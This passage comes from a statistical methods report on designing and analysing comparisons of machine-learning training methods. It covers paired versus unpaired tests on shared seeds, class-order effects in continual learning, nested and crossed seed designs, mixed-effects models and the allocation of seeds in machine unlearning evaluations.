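| Goal in training | Outcome | Correlation | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, unpaired | Paired width / unpaired width |
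|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Wealth inequality | 0.68 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 | 58% |
| Inequality | Wealth inequality | 0.91 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 | 32% |
| Balance | Wealth inequality | 0.96 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 | 22% |
| Output | Output per head | 0.92 | −1.7 to 4.7 | −9.2 to 12.1 | 30% |
| Inequality | Output per head | 0.95 | −1.2 to 5.4 | −12.0 to 16.2 | 23% |
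| Balance | Output per head | 0.99 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 | 10% |

The intervals are for the change that the basic income caused, with inequality as a Gini coefficient and output in units of 100,000. The last column closely matches the expected factor, √(1 − ρ). Pairing changed the conclusion about wealth inequality in two of the three cases. For output per head, it replaced intervals too wide to be useful with fairly narrow ones around zero.

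Sharma hypothesizes that training settles into one of a few distinct tax regimes, and that the seed largely determines which one. Adding a basic income would then move the policy a little within its regime and seldom push it into another. As evidence, Sharma compares the typical gap between the two versions on the same seed with the spread across seeds. The gap was only 6 to 15% of the spread for output per head, and 53 to 67% for wealth inequality. These ratios are compatible with the hypothesis, but they give largely the same information as the high correlations. Sharma does not identify the regimes or show that the two versions of a seed land in the same one.

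Sharma also expects the benefit to shrink when the seed does not control the main sources of variation, or when the two algorithms use it for different things. Both are common in comparisons of neural-network architectures.

### Same-seed correlations in ordinary training

Knopov and Shvai measured correlations in supervised training, using two public collections of trained networks. The first contains runs of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, where the two methods differ only in the optimiser or in the activation function (the non-linear step inside each unit). The second is MultiBERTs, which contains 25 copies of BERT, each pretrained from a different seed and then fine-tuned (trained further) on language tasks. In this collection, paired runs share a pretraining seed. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated for this report from the number of pairs by Fisher's transformation.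 These intervals are crude when there are only five pairs.

| Task | What differs between the methods | Pairs | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Optimiser | 10 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Activation function | 10 | −0.44 | −0.84 to 0.26 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | Fine-tuning learning rate | 25 | 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.74 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | Length of pretraining | 5 | −0.43 | −0.95 to 0.73 |
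| Sentence entailment (MNLI) | Length of pretraining | 5 | −0.51 | −0.96 to 0.68 |
| Sentence entailment (RTE) | Length of pretraining | 5 | 0.80 | −0.28 to 0.99 |

The two CIFAR-10 comparisons should favour seed sharing, because both methods use a network with the same layers, yet both estimated correlations are negative. This is weak evidence that the true correlations are negative, since ten uncorrelated pairs would often produce such values and the two comparisons share one set of ten runs. The networks are also tiny, with an average accuracy of about 49%. Still, the estimates make a correlation anywhere near Sharma's unlikely.

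The only estimate distinguishable from zero is the 0.48 for the learning-rate comparison, where the paired runs share a pretrained network as well as a seed number. Even so, the correlation is moderate. Knopov and Shvai also analysed 125 runs, in which they fine-tuned each of the 25 pretrained networks with five seeds. The choice of pretrained network explained 38% of the variance on SST-2 and MNLI and 13% on RTE, and the fine-tuning seed explained more than the pretrained network on all three tasks. The 0.80 for RTE, which is based on five pairs, is therefore probably inflated by chance.

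If the negative CIFAR-10 correlations were real, pairing would require more runs. Knopov and Shvai calculated how many runs a new experiment would need to show that the two methods are practically equivalent. The optimiser comparison would need 36 runs in 18 pairs, compared with 28 runs with independent seeds. The activation-function comparison would need 28 paired runs, compared with 20 independent ones.

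Sharma's results and those of Knopov and Shvai are compatible if the benefit of sharing seeds depends on what the seed controls. In the simulator, a seed seems to set something that has a large, lasting effect on both versions. In ordinary supervised training, it sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the instability of training erases most of their influence on the final score. Researchers should therefore expect a useful correlation where the seed also fixes a data split, a simulated world or a start bad enough to make training fail, but little correlation where it fixes only the starting weights and example order of a recipe that trains reliably.

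### Which test is valid on matched runs

The paired t-test is valid at any correlation between the two methods' results, so if sharing a seed doesn't make them correlated, pairing only loses degrees of freedom. The test does require the pairs to be independent of each other. If a researcher uses seed 1 twice on a fully deterministic machine, the second pair is a copy of the first, but the test treats it as an independent observation.

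The unpaired test's false-positive rate depends on the correlation between matched runs. With many trials and a nominal rate of 5%, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the false-positive rate to about 0.6%, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to about 11%. In Knopov and Shvai's negatively correlated comparisons, the unpaired intervals were narrower than the paired ones. Five or ten pairs are too few to tell whether that extra precision was real, which is a good reason to prefer the paired test, whose validity does not depend on the correlation.

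Using different seeds for the two methods, for example 1 to 5 for A and 6 to 10 for B, also makes an unpaired test valid. The runs are then independent by design, and the test has eight degrees of freedom instead of the four in a paired test. This is often the better design for three to five trials of ordinary network training, where the expected correlation between same-seed runs is low.

### Why the choice must come before the results

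A researcher who runs both the paired and unpaired tests and reports the smaller p-value gets a false positive about 7% of the time with five trials and 8% with three, if the scores are normal with equal variances and the true correlation is zero. If the true correlation is negative, the unpaired test is already too lenient and the rate is higher.

Pairing only when the observed correlation looks high has much the same effect as choosing whichever test has the smaller standard error. With equal numbers of runs, the paired standard error is smaller than the unpaired one exactly when the sample correlation is positive.

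Before the first run, the researcher therefore has to decide which seeds to use, whether the methods share them, and which test to apply. Reveron-Fonseca's study is a good model. Reveron-Fonseca set the two architectures, the training budget and the rule for drawing the seeds in a plan file, and the software stopped if anyone changed the plan. For the second part of the study, Reveron-Fonseca also specified the main contrasts in the plan and committed the analysis, including the test on the per-seed differences, before opening the final set of maps. Reveron-Fonseca added another control after seeing 46 of the first 80 runs and labelled that comparison exploratory. One weakness of the first part is that three of its 30 seeds came from a pilot in which the agent with a memory had already won on all three. Reveron-Fonseca excluded those seeds from the second part and drew 20 new ones.

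## What does changing the class order or class split do to a comparison?

Two runs that share a class permutation solve the same problem, and its difficulty still affects their final scores, whereas runs that share only a random seed have usually diverged by the end of training. If a permutation lowers both methods' accuracy, the shared drop cancels in the difference between them, as in the worked example with five permutations. Shared permutations are the clearest case for pairing, but the benefit depends on how far the same permutations are hard for both methods.

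### What makes an order hard

In class-incremental learning, the class order determines which classes the network learns together and which it learns last. If cats and dogs come in the same task, the network gets direct practice at telling them apart, but if dogs come nine tasks after cats, it has at most a few stored cat images to compare them with. Every method that works without the full old data has this problem, so orders that separate similar classes should be hard for all of them.

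Lai and colleagues found the opposite. They measured the similarity of class names with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and scored each order by the similarity between classes in neighbouring tasks. For most methods, accuracy rose with this score. Their hard orders put similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task, while their easy orders spread them over different tasks. They attribute the lower accuracy on hard orders to forgetting, because the weights have to change a great deal when a task is very unlike the one before it.

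Bell and Lawrence (2022) found the opposite in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*. Their networks sorted striped patterns into two categories, and each task used different stripes. They computed the distance between every pair of tasks, then compared the shortest route through all the tasks with the longest. Over 20 sets of tasks, average forgetting (the drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy) was 5.6 percentage points lower on the longest route, where neighbouring tasks were least alike, than on the shortest. They had predicted that the shortest route would produce less forgetting. Neither route differed significantly from a random one.

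The disagreement may arise because Lai and colleagues regrouped the classes, which changed the tasks themselves, while Bell and Lawrence reordered whole tasks. Researchers can't yet reliably tell an easy order from a hard one by looking at it, so it is safer to draw orders at random and run both methods on each.

### How much the order changes the score

Bell and Lawrence also compared reordering with reseeding. They first generated 21 sets of three tasks and trained one network on each set in the original order and another with the last two tasks swapped. The swap changed average accuracy by 6 points and average forgetting by 11 (p < 0.0001). They used an unpaired test, although each task set had one run in each order. If some task sets are harder than others, the test was too conservative, but the effect was large enough to be significant anyway.

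A second experiment used 14 sets of six tasks and trained three networks on each set: a baseline, a rerun of the same order with a new seed, and a run in a new random order. Reseeding changed average forgetting by about 0.5 points and average accuracy by about 5. Reordering changed both significantly more (p = 0.012). Bell and Lawrence call this an independent test, which would normally have 26 degrees of freedom, but their t of 2.56 gives p = 0.012 only with about 13. A paired test on 14 sets has 13 degrees of freedom, and Welch's test has about 13 when one group varies far more than the other. The paired test is appropriate here because both changes are measured from the same baseline run.

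Lai and colleagues made the most complete measurement, running all 90 orders of their six-class problem. Their gap of up to 20 points is for one method, Hide-Prompt, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the method. These are the lowest and highest accuracies for six methods that start from a pretrained network, on six classes from each of two image collections.

| Method | CIFAR-100, lowest to highest (%) | Gap | ImageNet-R, lowest to highest (%) | Gap |
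|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.8 to 92.5 | 20.7 | 57.8 to 83.4 | 25.7 |
| CODA-Prompt | 64.7 to 87.0 | 22.3 | 18.7 to 57.8 | 39.0 |
| Hide-Prompt | 72.5 to 91.2 | 18.7 | 65.9 to 83.0 | 17.1 |
| MOS | 92.2 to 97.7 | 5.5 | 85.6 to 92.0 | 6.4 |
| EASE | 95.3 to 95.8 | 0.5 | 88.2 to 88.8 | 0.5 |
| RanPAC | 98.5 to 98.8 | 0.3 | 90.9 to 96.3 | 5.4 |

The gap between the highest and lowest of 90 scores exaggerates the typical variation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the gap is about five standard deviations, so a 20-point gap means a standard deviation of about 4 points. The gap also includes ordinary run-to-run noise. Noise alone could produce the 5.5-point gap for MOS if repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

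To separate the effect of class order from seed noise, a researcher has to vary each while holding the other fixed. In *PatchAdaNet*, Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran 15 seeds with one class order, then five random orders with one seed. They did this for two versions of a class-incremental method, one using a convolutional network (CNN) and one using a vision transformer (ViT).

| Data | Network | Standard deviation over 15 seeds | Standard deviation over 5 orders |
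|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 1.1 | 1.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the order mattered about four to six times as much as the seed. On CIFAR-100, it mattered no more than the seed for the ViT and less for the CNN, whose accuracy ranged from 17.9% to 28.5% across seeds. For both networks on CIFAR-100, all five random orders gave higher accuracy than any of the 15 runs with the fixed order. The fixed order may be hard for both networks, a shared difficulty that pairing would remove. But a difference in settings between the two experiments would produce the same pattern.

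On a third collection, miniImageNet, the CNN scored between 20.9% and 24.4% with four of the five orders and 14.2% with the fifth. An average over three orders would be roughly 22% without the fifth order and 19.5% with it. The seed runs on miniImageNet can't serve as a comparison because they average 51.6%, the same figure that Aouaidjia and colleagues give for an easier setting, in which the model knows which task each image belongs to.

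Class order also affects results when a network labels each pixel instead of the whole image. Yuan, Zhao and Shi (2024), in *Learning at a Glance*, trained one such method on five orders of 20 object classes. The score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, ranged from 60.2% to 67.5% across all classes and from 32.1% to 46.5% on the five that came last, so much of the difference probably comes from which classes are learned late. They report the spread as ±2.53, a standard deviation calculated with a divisor of five, while the usual divisor, n − 1 = 4, gives 2.83.

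### When sharing an order makes the comparison sharper

Pairing removes only the variation across orders that the two methods share. Scores for one method at a time, such as those above, put an upper limit on the correlation between two methods but do not determine it.

For the CNN and the ViT on CIFAR-10, if the variation over seeds is a fair measure of run-to-run noise, noise makes up 0.7²/2.6², or about 7%, of the CNN's variance across class orders and about 3% of the ViT's. Even if the effects of class order were perfectly correlated between the two networks, this noise would limit the correlation between their scores to √(0.93 × 0.97) = 0.95. At that correlation, the paired standard error would be less than a quarter of the unpaired one. Real pairs of methods will have a lower correlation, but it can be much lower and still exceed 0.31, the break-even value for five trials.

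Pairing helps much less when one method is far more sensitive to order than the other. On miniImageNet, the standard deviation over orders was 3.8 for the CNN and 0.9 for the ViT, so pairing would remove at most 45% of the variance of the difference, even with perfect correlation. If both networks ran on the same five orders, the ViT scored at least 24% on the order where the CNN scored 14.2%. In the six-class results on CIFAR-100, L2P and RanPAC differ even more in sensitivity. If the gaps are used in place of standard deviations, pairing would remove about 3% of the variance.

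This case is common because many new methods aim to be more stable than their predecessors. The paired test remains valid, and the scatter of the differences correctly reflects the baseline's instability. Drawing separate random orders for each method would gain little, even with only three trials. Because the variances differ, the unpaired test has to take Welch's form, which would have about 2.2 degrees of freedom with the miniImageNet spreads, compared with 2 for the paired test.

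Skew in the scores is another reason to look at the differences between methods. Lai and colleagues describe accuracy across orders as nearly normal, but they tested normality only after a Box–Cox transformation, which raises every score to the power that makes the set look most normal. A power of 1 would leave the shape unchanged, but the best power was 11.9 for L2P on CIFAR-100 and −13.0 for MOS, so the untransformed scores were clearly skewed. If both methods' scores are skewed in the same way, the differences should be closer to normal than the scores are.

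The same seed number can produce different class orders in different programs, so a researcher who compares two published implementations should write out the list of orders once and use it in both.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used matched sequences at a larger scale. To test whether networks gradually lose the ability to learn, they trained them on thousands of two-class problems in succession, such as cats against houses. They ran each algorithm once on each of the same 30 sequences of class pairs. This is a paired design with 30 blocks, but their plots show a mean and a band of one standard error for each algorithm separately, which does not use the pairing. Leaving out the pairing probably loses little precision here, because randomly drawn sequences of thousands of problems should differ little in average difficulty.

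Dohare and colleagues do not specify shared class orders in their methods section for the other experiment, in which a network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. The plots again show the mean and standard error over 30 runs, not a test of the difference. The network kept training on all the old classes, so it had little chance to forget them. Dohare and colleagues found no correlation between when a class arrived and how accurately the network recognised it. This does not show that every order gives the same overall accuracy, but it fits the idea that order matters mainly where old data are missing.

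### One fixed order

Much of the class-incremental literature uses a single class order. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, which compares methods given the same amount of memory, describe the common setting as shuffling the classes with random seed 1993. They trace it to the 2017 paper by Rebuffi and colleagues that introduced iCaRL, an early and widely used method. Using the same order for every method keeps any of them from gaining from an easier one, and it lets readers compare results across papers.

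A comparison on one fixed class order holds only for that order. Suppose B's gain over A is normally distributed across all possible orders, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2 points. A is then truly better on about 31% of orders. If the fixed order is one of these, adding seeds narrows the interval around A's advantage on that order, which makes the wrong general conclusion look more certain. The results can't reveal this problem because a single order provides no information about how much the gain varies between orders.

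When a whole field uses the same class order, that order may also affect which methods get published, because researchers tune their methods on it and are more likely to publish those that do well on it. Some of the reported progress could therefore come from adapting to that order. Testing the leading methods on newly drawn orders would show how much.

### Known and unknown classes, kept and forgotten classes

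The same reasoning applies wherever a researcher assigns classes to different roles, such as in open-set recognition, where a method must flag images from unfamiliar classes. If the known classes include cars and the unknown ones include trucks, the task is hard for any method because trucks look like cars. It is easier if the only unknown vehicle is a ship. Choosing four unknown classes out of ten gives 210 possible splits. A sound design draws several of these at random, for example five, and trains both methods on each.

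A comparison is no longer paired when a researcher copies the baseline's score from an earlier paper that used other splits. Suppose the score varies across splits with a standard deviation of 4 points. If each method is averaged over its own five splits, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 4 × √(2/5) ≈ 2.5 points, even if the methods are identical. A reader cannot tell this chance difference from a real gain unless the earlier paper lists its splits and the new experiment reuses them.

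Class unlearning methods are usually judged against a network retrained from scratch without the class to be forgotten, and the difficulty of the task depends on which class that is. Removing cats is likely to harm the recognition of dogs, since the network uses many of the same features for both, while removing ships should do less damage. Two unlearning methods should therefore forget the same classes, and a paired test should match their results by class.

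When a dataset has only ten classes, a researcher can test forgetting each class in turn, which leaves no uncertainty from the choice of class. A paired t-test on the ten differences between two methods treats the classes as a sample from a wider population, which makes sense only if the researcher wants to generalise to other classes of the same kind.

### How many random orders are enough?

Lai and colleagues argue that sampling class orders at random is infeasible. A problem with 100 classes in ten tasks has about 10⁹² possible orders, and the usual three samples cover a tiny fraction of them. They derive a bound that requires about 20,000 random orders to estimate a method's mean accuracy to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

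This argument confuses the size of a population with the size of the sample needed to estimate its average. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, gives a sufficient sample size for a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ:

L ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3.69/0.02, or about 184 orders, whether there are 90 possible orders or 10⁹². The inequality also holds for sampling without replacement.

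The bound of Lai and colleagues has ln(2|Ω|/δ) instead of ln(2/δ), where |Ω| is the number of possible orders. The extra factor comes from a union bound, which guarantees that many estimates are all accurate at once. They divide the permitted failure probability among all |Ω| orders, but this is unnecessary because there is only one estimate, the sample mean. They also replace the number of orders with a larger approximation. With the true count of about 10⁹², their formula gives about 10,800 instead of 20,000.

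The error in their condition shows up in the six-class problem, where |Ω| = 90 and the condition requires L(90 − L)/89 to be at least 409. The left side never exceeds 23 and falls to zero at L = 90, so the condition fails even for a researcher who has run every order and knows the mean exactly.

The figure of 184 is a worst case that allows accuracies from 0 to 100%, and its tolerance of 10 points is too coarse to compare methods. In practice, the number of orders needed depends on the actual spread. If accuracy varies across orders with a standard deviation of 4 points, about 61 random orders give one method's mean to within 1 point. If the difference between two methods on the same order has a standard deviation of only 1 point, seven orders are enough to estimate the average gain to within 1 point, even with the larger multiplier that small samples need.

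Lai and colleagues also reported that using three random orders biases the mean and severely underestimates the variance. A random sample does not bias the mean, though it can miss the mean by chance. On each dataset, they used the same three seeds (0, 42 and 1993) for every method, so one unusually easy set of three orders would raise many methods' averages together. That would be a single chance event rather than repeated evidence of bias.

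Lai and colleagues' variance formula for the usual protocol of three class orders divides the sum of squared deviations by 3 instead of 2, so on average it gives two thirds of the true variance. The standard deviation of three normal scores calculated this way averages 72% of the true value, and it falls below half the true value about 31% of the time. With the correct divisor, the average is 89%. The standard formula therefore removes most of the shortfall, but three orders are still far too few to describe the spread well, as Lai and colleagues conclude.

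### Deliberately easy and hard orders

Their alternative protocol, EDGE, keeps one of the three random orders and replaces the other two with orders built from the similarity of class names, one that should be easy and one that should be hard. They claim that including extreme orders cuts the required sample to about 50 when the easiest and hardest orders differ by 10 points. But if all scores lie within a band of 10 points, any single order is already within 10 points of the mean. The reduction comes from assuming a narrow band, and that assumption would reduce the required sample for random orders just as much.

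EDGE estimates the range more accurately than three random orders do. For Hide-Prompt on CIFAR-100, the true range was 72.5% to 91.2%. EDGE gave 73.0% to 90.8%, and the three random orders gave 79.7% to 90.7%. The range can matter to someone who deploys a system and cannot control the order in which new classes arrive. Among methods trained from scratch, the random orders ranked the worst cases of EWC and DER wrongly. They gave minima of 26.2% for EWC and 24.2% for DER, while the true minima were 12.5% and 16.8%. EDGE ranked the two correctly, although it put DER's minimum at 26.4%. EDGE can also miss an extreme by a wide margin. For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, the best of the 90 orders reached 53.3%, but EDGE's best reached only 43.3%.

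A t-test on the three EDGE orders, paired or unpaired, is invalid because it assumes that the orders are drawn at random, and EDGE selects two of them because they should be unusually easy or hard. If B beats A by 0.5 points on a typical order, by 1 point on the easiest and by 6 points on the hardest, the average gain over the three EDGE orders is 2.5 points. This is five times the typical gain, because the extremes make up two thirds of the sample but only a tiny fraction of all orders. The standard deviation is also too large, which lowers the t-statistic. If the easy and hard orders lie 2.5 true standard deviations from the mean, as the extremes of 90 normal scores do on average, and the random order lies at the mean, the formula that EDGE uses gives about twice the true standard deviation. A researcher who wants both a significance test and a stress test can run the t-test on randomly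 drawn orders and report the easy and hard orders separately.

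## How should seeds and class permutations be combined in one test?

An experiment that varies both the class permutation and the random seed produces a grid of runs, and two grids of the same size can support very different claims. The sample size for a test is the number of *units of replication*, the things that the researcher independently redrew. This is often smaller than the number of runs.

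The right unit depends on the claim. Williams borrows a distinction from experimental design. A *fixed factor* has particular values that the researcher wants to compare, such as methods A and B. A *random factor* has values drawn from a large set to which the researcher wants to generalise. The class permutation is a random factor if the claim is about class orders in general, and a fixed factor if it is about a single standard order.

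The four grids below list the seeds that each method uses on each permutation.

### One seed number for everything

Many programs use a single number to draw the class order and to set the weights.

| Class permutation | Seeds for A | Seeds for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

If a researcher redraws the class order and the set of weights together three times, the test is a paired t-test on the three differences between the methods, with two degrees of freedom. The conclusion applies to new class orders and new training randomness. The test is sound, but order and seed are *confounded*, so no analysis can separate their effects on the spread of the differences.

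*Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) uses this kind of design in its CIFAR-10 experiments. Its networks learn from errors sent back through random connections, and each replicate redraws those connections together with the initial weights, the sampling of examples and the augmentation, where they apply. The paper warns that reusing the same seed numbers at several network widths does not make the widths independent replicates.

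### New seeds on one fixed permutation

| Class permutation | Seeds for A | Seeds for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

Only the training randomness varies here. The six runs are independent, so an unpaired test on the runs is correct, preferably Welch's t-test. The result applies only to this class order, however many seeds the researcher adds.

Knopov and Shvai state the general rule that a run must repeat every random stage that the compared methods would repeat. If two methods normally include pretraining but every run starts from the same pretrained network, the comparison estimates a narrower quantity than the difference between the methods.

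### Every seed on every permutation

| Class permutation | Seeds for A | Seeds for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

In this *crossed* design each method has nine runs, but they come from only three permutations and three seeds. If method B happens to do better with seed 2, it may do so on every permutation, and a permutation may likewise favour one method across all seeds. Differences that share a seed or a permutation can therefore be correlated.

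Write τ² for the variance of the methods' true gap between permutations, ω² for its variance between seeds, and σ² for the remaining noise in a single run. With P permutations and S seeds, the variance of the average gap is

τ²/P + ω²/S + 2σ²/(P × S).

Averaging over seeds within each permutation and then running a paired t-test on the averages accounts for the first and last terms but not the middle one, because a seed that favours B in every permutation shifts all the averages by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. Williams points to the quasi-F test, which is designed for two random factors. Rasmussen used it in the 1990s for experiments that crossed training sets with test examples.

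In ordinary network training, ω² is probably small, but it may be large if the seed selects a pretrained network or a data split. Unless the seed selects something that takes a lot of compute to redraw, the simplest remedy is to avoid the crossed design by using new seeds for every permutation, which takes no extra compute.

Reveron-Fonseca's comparison of agents with and without a memory is a fully crossed experiment, with test maps in place of permutations. The final networks from 30 training seeds played each of 64 maps three times. If the claim concerns only those 64 maps, the variation between maps adds no uncertainty, and 21 seeds are enough to estimate the gap between the agents to within 5 percentage points. If the claim concerns new maps, the same precision takes 178 seeds, because the choice of 64 maps alone contributes about 4.7 points to the uncertainty. Estimating the score of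 the agent without a memory that precisely on new maps would require more maps, however many seeds were used.

### Fresh seeds for every permutation

| Class permutation | Seeds for A | Seeds for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 7, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 12 |
| 3 | 13, 14, 15 | 16, 17, 18 |

In this *nested* design, each seed belongs to one permutation. The researcher averages A's runs and B's runs within each permutation, takes the difference, and runs a paired t-test on the three differences. The permutation is the unit of replication, so with P permutations the test has P − 1 degrees of freedom. The claim covers new class orders and new seeds.

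The variance of the average gap follows in two steps. On any one permutation, the true gap differs from its overall mean with variance τ². The average of A's S runs adds noise with variance σ²/S, and B's average adds the same amount. Each permutation's difference therefore has variance τ² + 2σ²/S, and the mean of P independent differences has variance

(τ² + 2σ²/S)/P.

More seeds shrink only the noise term, while more permutations shrink both. The general difficulty of a permutation cancels, as in any paired comparison.

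### Counting every run as independent

*False replication*, or pseudoreplication, means treating related observations as independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one simulated network. All the packets share one layout, one movement pattern and one seed, so the experiment has a single replicate, and a confidence interval calculated as if there were a million would be far too narrow.

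The same error can easily occur when seeds are nested in permutations. Suppose τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.75, in squared percentage points, and the researcher can run each method 15 times. With five permutations and three seeds, the variance of the average gap is (1 + 1.5/3)/5 = 0.30, which gives a standard error of 0.55. The multiplier for four degrees of freedom is 2.78, so the 95% interval extends about 1.52 points either side of the estimate.

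Now suppose the researcher matches the runs into 15 pairs and runs a paired t-test on all 15 differences. The differences have an expected sample variance of about 2.36, which gives a standard error of √(2.36/15) = 0.40. The multiplier for 14 degrees of freedom is only 2.14.

| Runs per method | Analysis | Degrees of freedom | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 permutations × 3 seeds | Average within permutations, then pair | 4 | 1.52 |
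| 5 permutations × 3 seeds | 15 pairs wrongly taken as independent | 14 | 0.85 |
| 15 permutations × 1 seed | 15 pairs | 14 | 0.88 |

The wrong analysis almost halves the width of the interval without adding information. If the two methods were equally good on average, it would give a significant difference about 15% of the time instead of 5%. The interval in the bottom row is valid and nearly as narrow, and it takes the same compute.

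For a fixed total of N = P × S runs per method, the variance of the average gap equals (Sτ² + 2σ²)/N, which is smallest at S = 1. If every run takes the same compute, one seed on each of many permutations is therefore the best design for testing the average gap. Repeated seeds are still useful for measuring τ² and σ² separately, or when only a few permutations are available. They can't replace permutations, though, because with five permutations and unlimited seeds, the half-width in this example would still be 1.24 points.

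*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) demonstrates the error on real data. It compares two settings of a penalty across several datasets and conditions, with repeated seeds and two ways of selecting the final model from each run. Its original plan produced 90 pairs for each base method, counting both selections from the same run as separate pairs. The paper estimates that this count overstates the sample size roughly tenfold. The difference is significant at the conventional threshold with 90 pairs, but the same average difference is not significant when each combination of dataset and condition counts once. The paper reports the larger analysis only as a warning and bases its conclusions on the smaller one.

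### The mixed-effects model

All four designs are special cases of a *mixed-effects model*, which contains both fixed and random factors. The additive model from which Williams derives the paired test is the simplest version, and it can be extended with *interaction* terms. For a nested experiment, the score of method i on permutation p with seed s is

score = μ + αᵢ + βₚ + γᵢₚ + εᵢₚₛ.

Here μ is the overall mean, αᵢ is the fixed effect of the method, βₚ is the difficulty of the permutation, and ε is the run noise. The interaction γᵢₚ measures how much better a permutation suits one method than the other, and τ² is the variance of the difference in γ between methods B and A. Software estimates all the variances together and uses them to calculate the standard error of the gap. A crossed design needs further terms for the seeds.

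For a balanced nested design, a mixed model gives the same result as averaging over seeds within each class permutation and running a paired t-test on the averages. *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* (McNabb and Murayama, 2021) shows this with simulated data from 12 clusters, which play the role of class permutations and each have repeated measurements under both conditions. Both tests gave t = 2.51 with 11 degrees of freedom and p = 0.029. The results match exactly only if each cluster has the same number of measurements and the design is not crossed. If one run out of 30 crashes, the two results will still be close.

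The simplest mixed model leaves out the interaction between method and permutation, so it wrongly assumes that B's advantage is identical on every permutation. In the example with five permutations and three seeds, that model would give a half-width of about 0.75 points, even narrower than the incorrect 0.85. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, simulated this error for neuroscience experiments. When the analysis ignored variation in the true effect between clusters, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to as much as 20 to 50%.

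Aarts and colleagues advise against averaging because it discards information and can lose power. McNabb and Murayama dispute the loss of power. They found that mixed models detected more effects in earlier simulations by Aarts and colleagues because the test used was too lenient with few clusters, which also produced more false positives. They also found that the software often fails to fit the model properly in small samples. With few clusters and weak clustering, over 20% of fits were *singular*, meaning the software could not estimate all the variances. Bloom, Thieu and Bolger (2022) reply in *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data* that Bayesian versions of the model largely avoid such failures.

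For comparisons of training methods, McNabb and Murayama's argument for averaging is the stronger one when the design is balanced and there are few permutations. Three to five permutations are too few to estimate τ² well in any software, and a Bayesian analysis would then depend heavily on its prior. Averaging also makes the sample size obvious. The mixed model is worth its complexity when seeds and permutations are crossed, when the numbers of runs are very unequal, or when there are other random factors.

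### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

Machine unlearning has two random stages: training the network, and then removing some of its training data, such as every image of one class. Because training takes a lot of compute, researchers commonly train one network and repeat only the unlearning, typically three to ten times, which gives a nested design with a single block.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, measured what this practice misses. They trained 75 image classifiers from different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. They did this for two versions of CIFAR-100, one with the original 100 classes and one with 20 broader classes, and chose five classes to forget in each. They measured accuracy on the forgotten class (*forget accuracy*) and on the remaining classes (*retain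 accuracy*).

With I trained networks and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)/I,

where σ²_train is the variance between trained networks and σ²_unlearn is the variance between unlearning runs on the same network. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from training, σ²_train/(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn). At 0, all the variation comes from the unlearning runs. At 1, repeating the unlearning always gives the same result.

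| Unlearning method | ICC, forget accuracy | ICC, retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random Labels | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| UNSIR | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| SSD, original code | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| SSD, corrected code | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are averages over the forgotten classes and both datasets. SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forgotten data, should involve no randomness. Lanyon and colleagues found that the original code's results depended on how it grouped the examples into batches, and they corrected this. The corrected method always produces the same unlearned network from a given trained network, so repeating it on that network adds no information. Its forget accuracy still varies between trained networks, with a standard deviation of about 21 points.

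More unlearning runs cannot make up for a missing training seed because J divides only σ²_unlearn. For UNSIR's forget accuracy, σ²_train is 38.6 and σ²_unlearn is 22.9. With one trained network and ten unlearning runs, the average has a standard deviation of √(38.6 + 2.3) = 6.4 points. A researcher who has only those ten runs would estimate the standard error from their scatter as about √(22.9/10) = 1.5 points, less than a quarter of the true figure. Ten trained networks with one unlearning run each would reduce the standard deviation to 2.5 points.

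Since unlearning is much cheaper than training, it can still pay to repeat it a few times on each network. Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number of unlearning runs per network for a fixed budget:

J = √[ (1 − ICC)/ICC × (cost of one training run)/(cost of one unlearning run) ],

rounded up. The rest of the budget sets the number of trained networks. For UNSIR, training takes about 995 seconds and unlearning about 25, plus 180 seconds to evaluate the result. With the two variances above, the formula gives 1.7, so two unlearning runs per network. These are the options for a budget of ten hours.

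| Unlearning runs per network | Trained networks | Standard deviation of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
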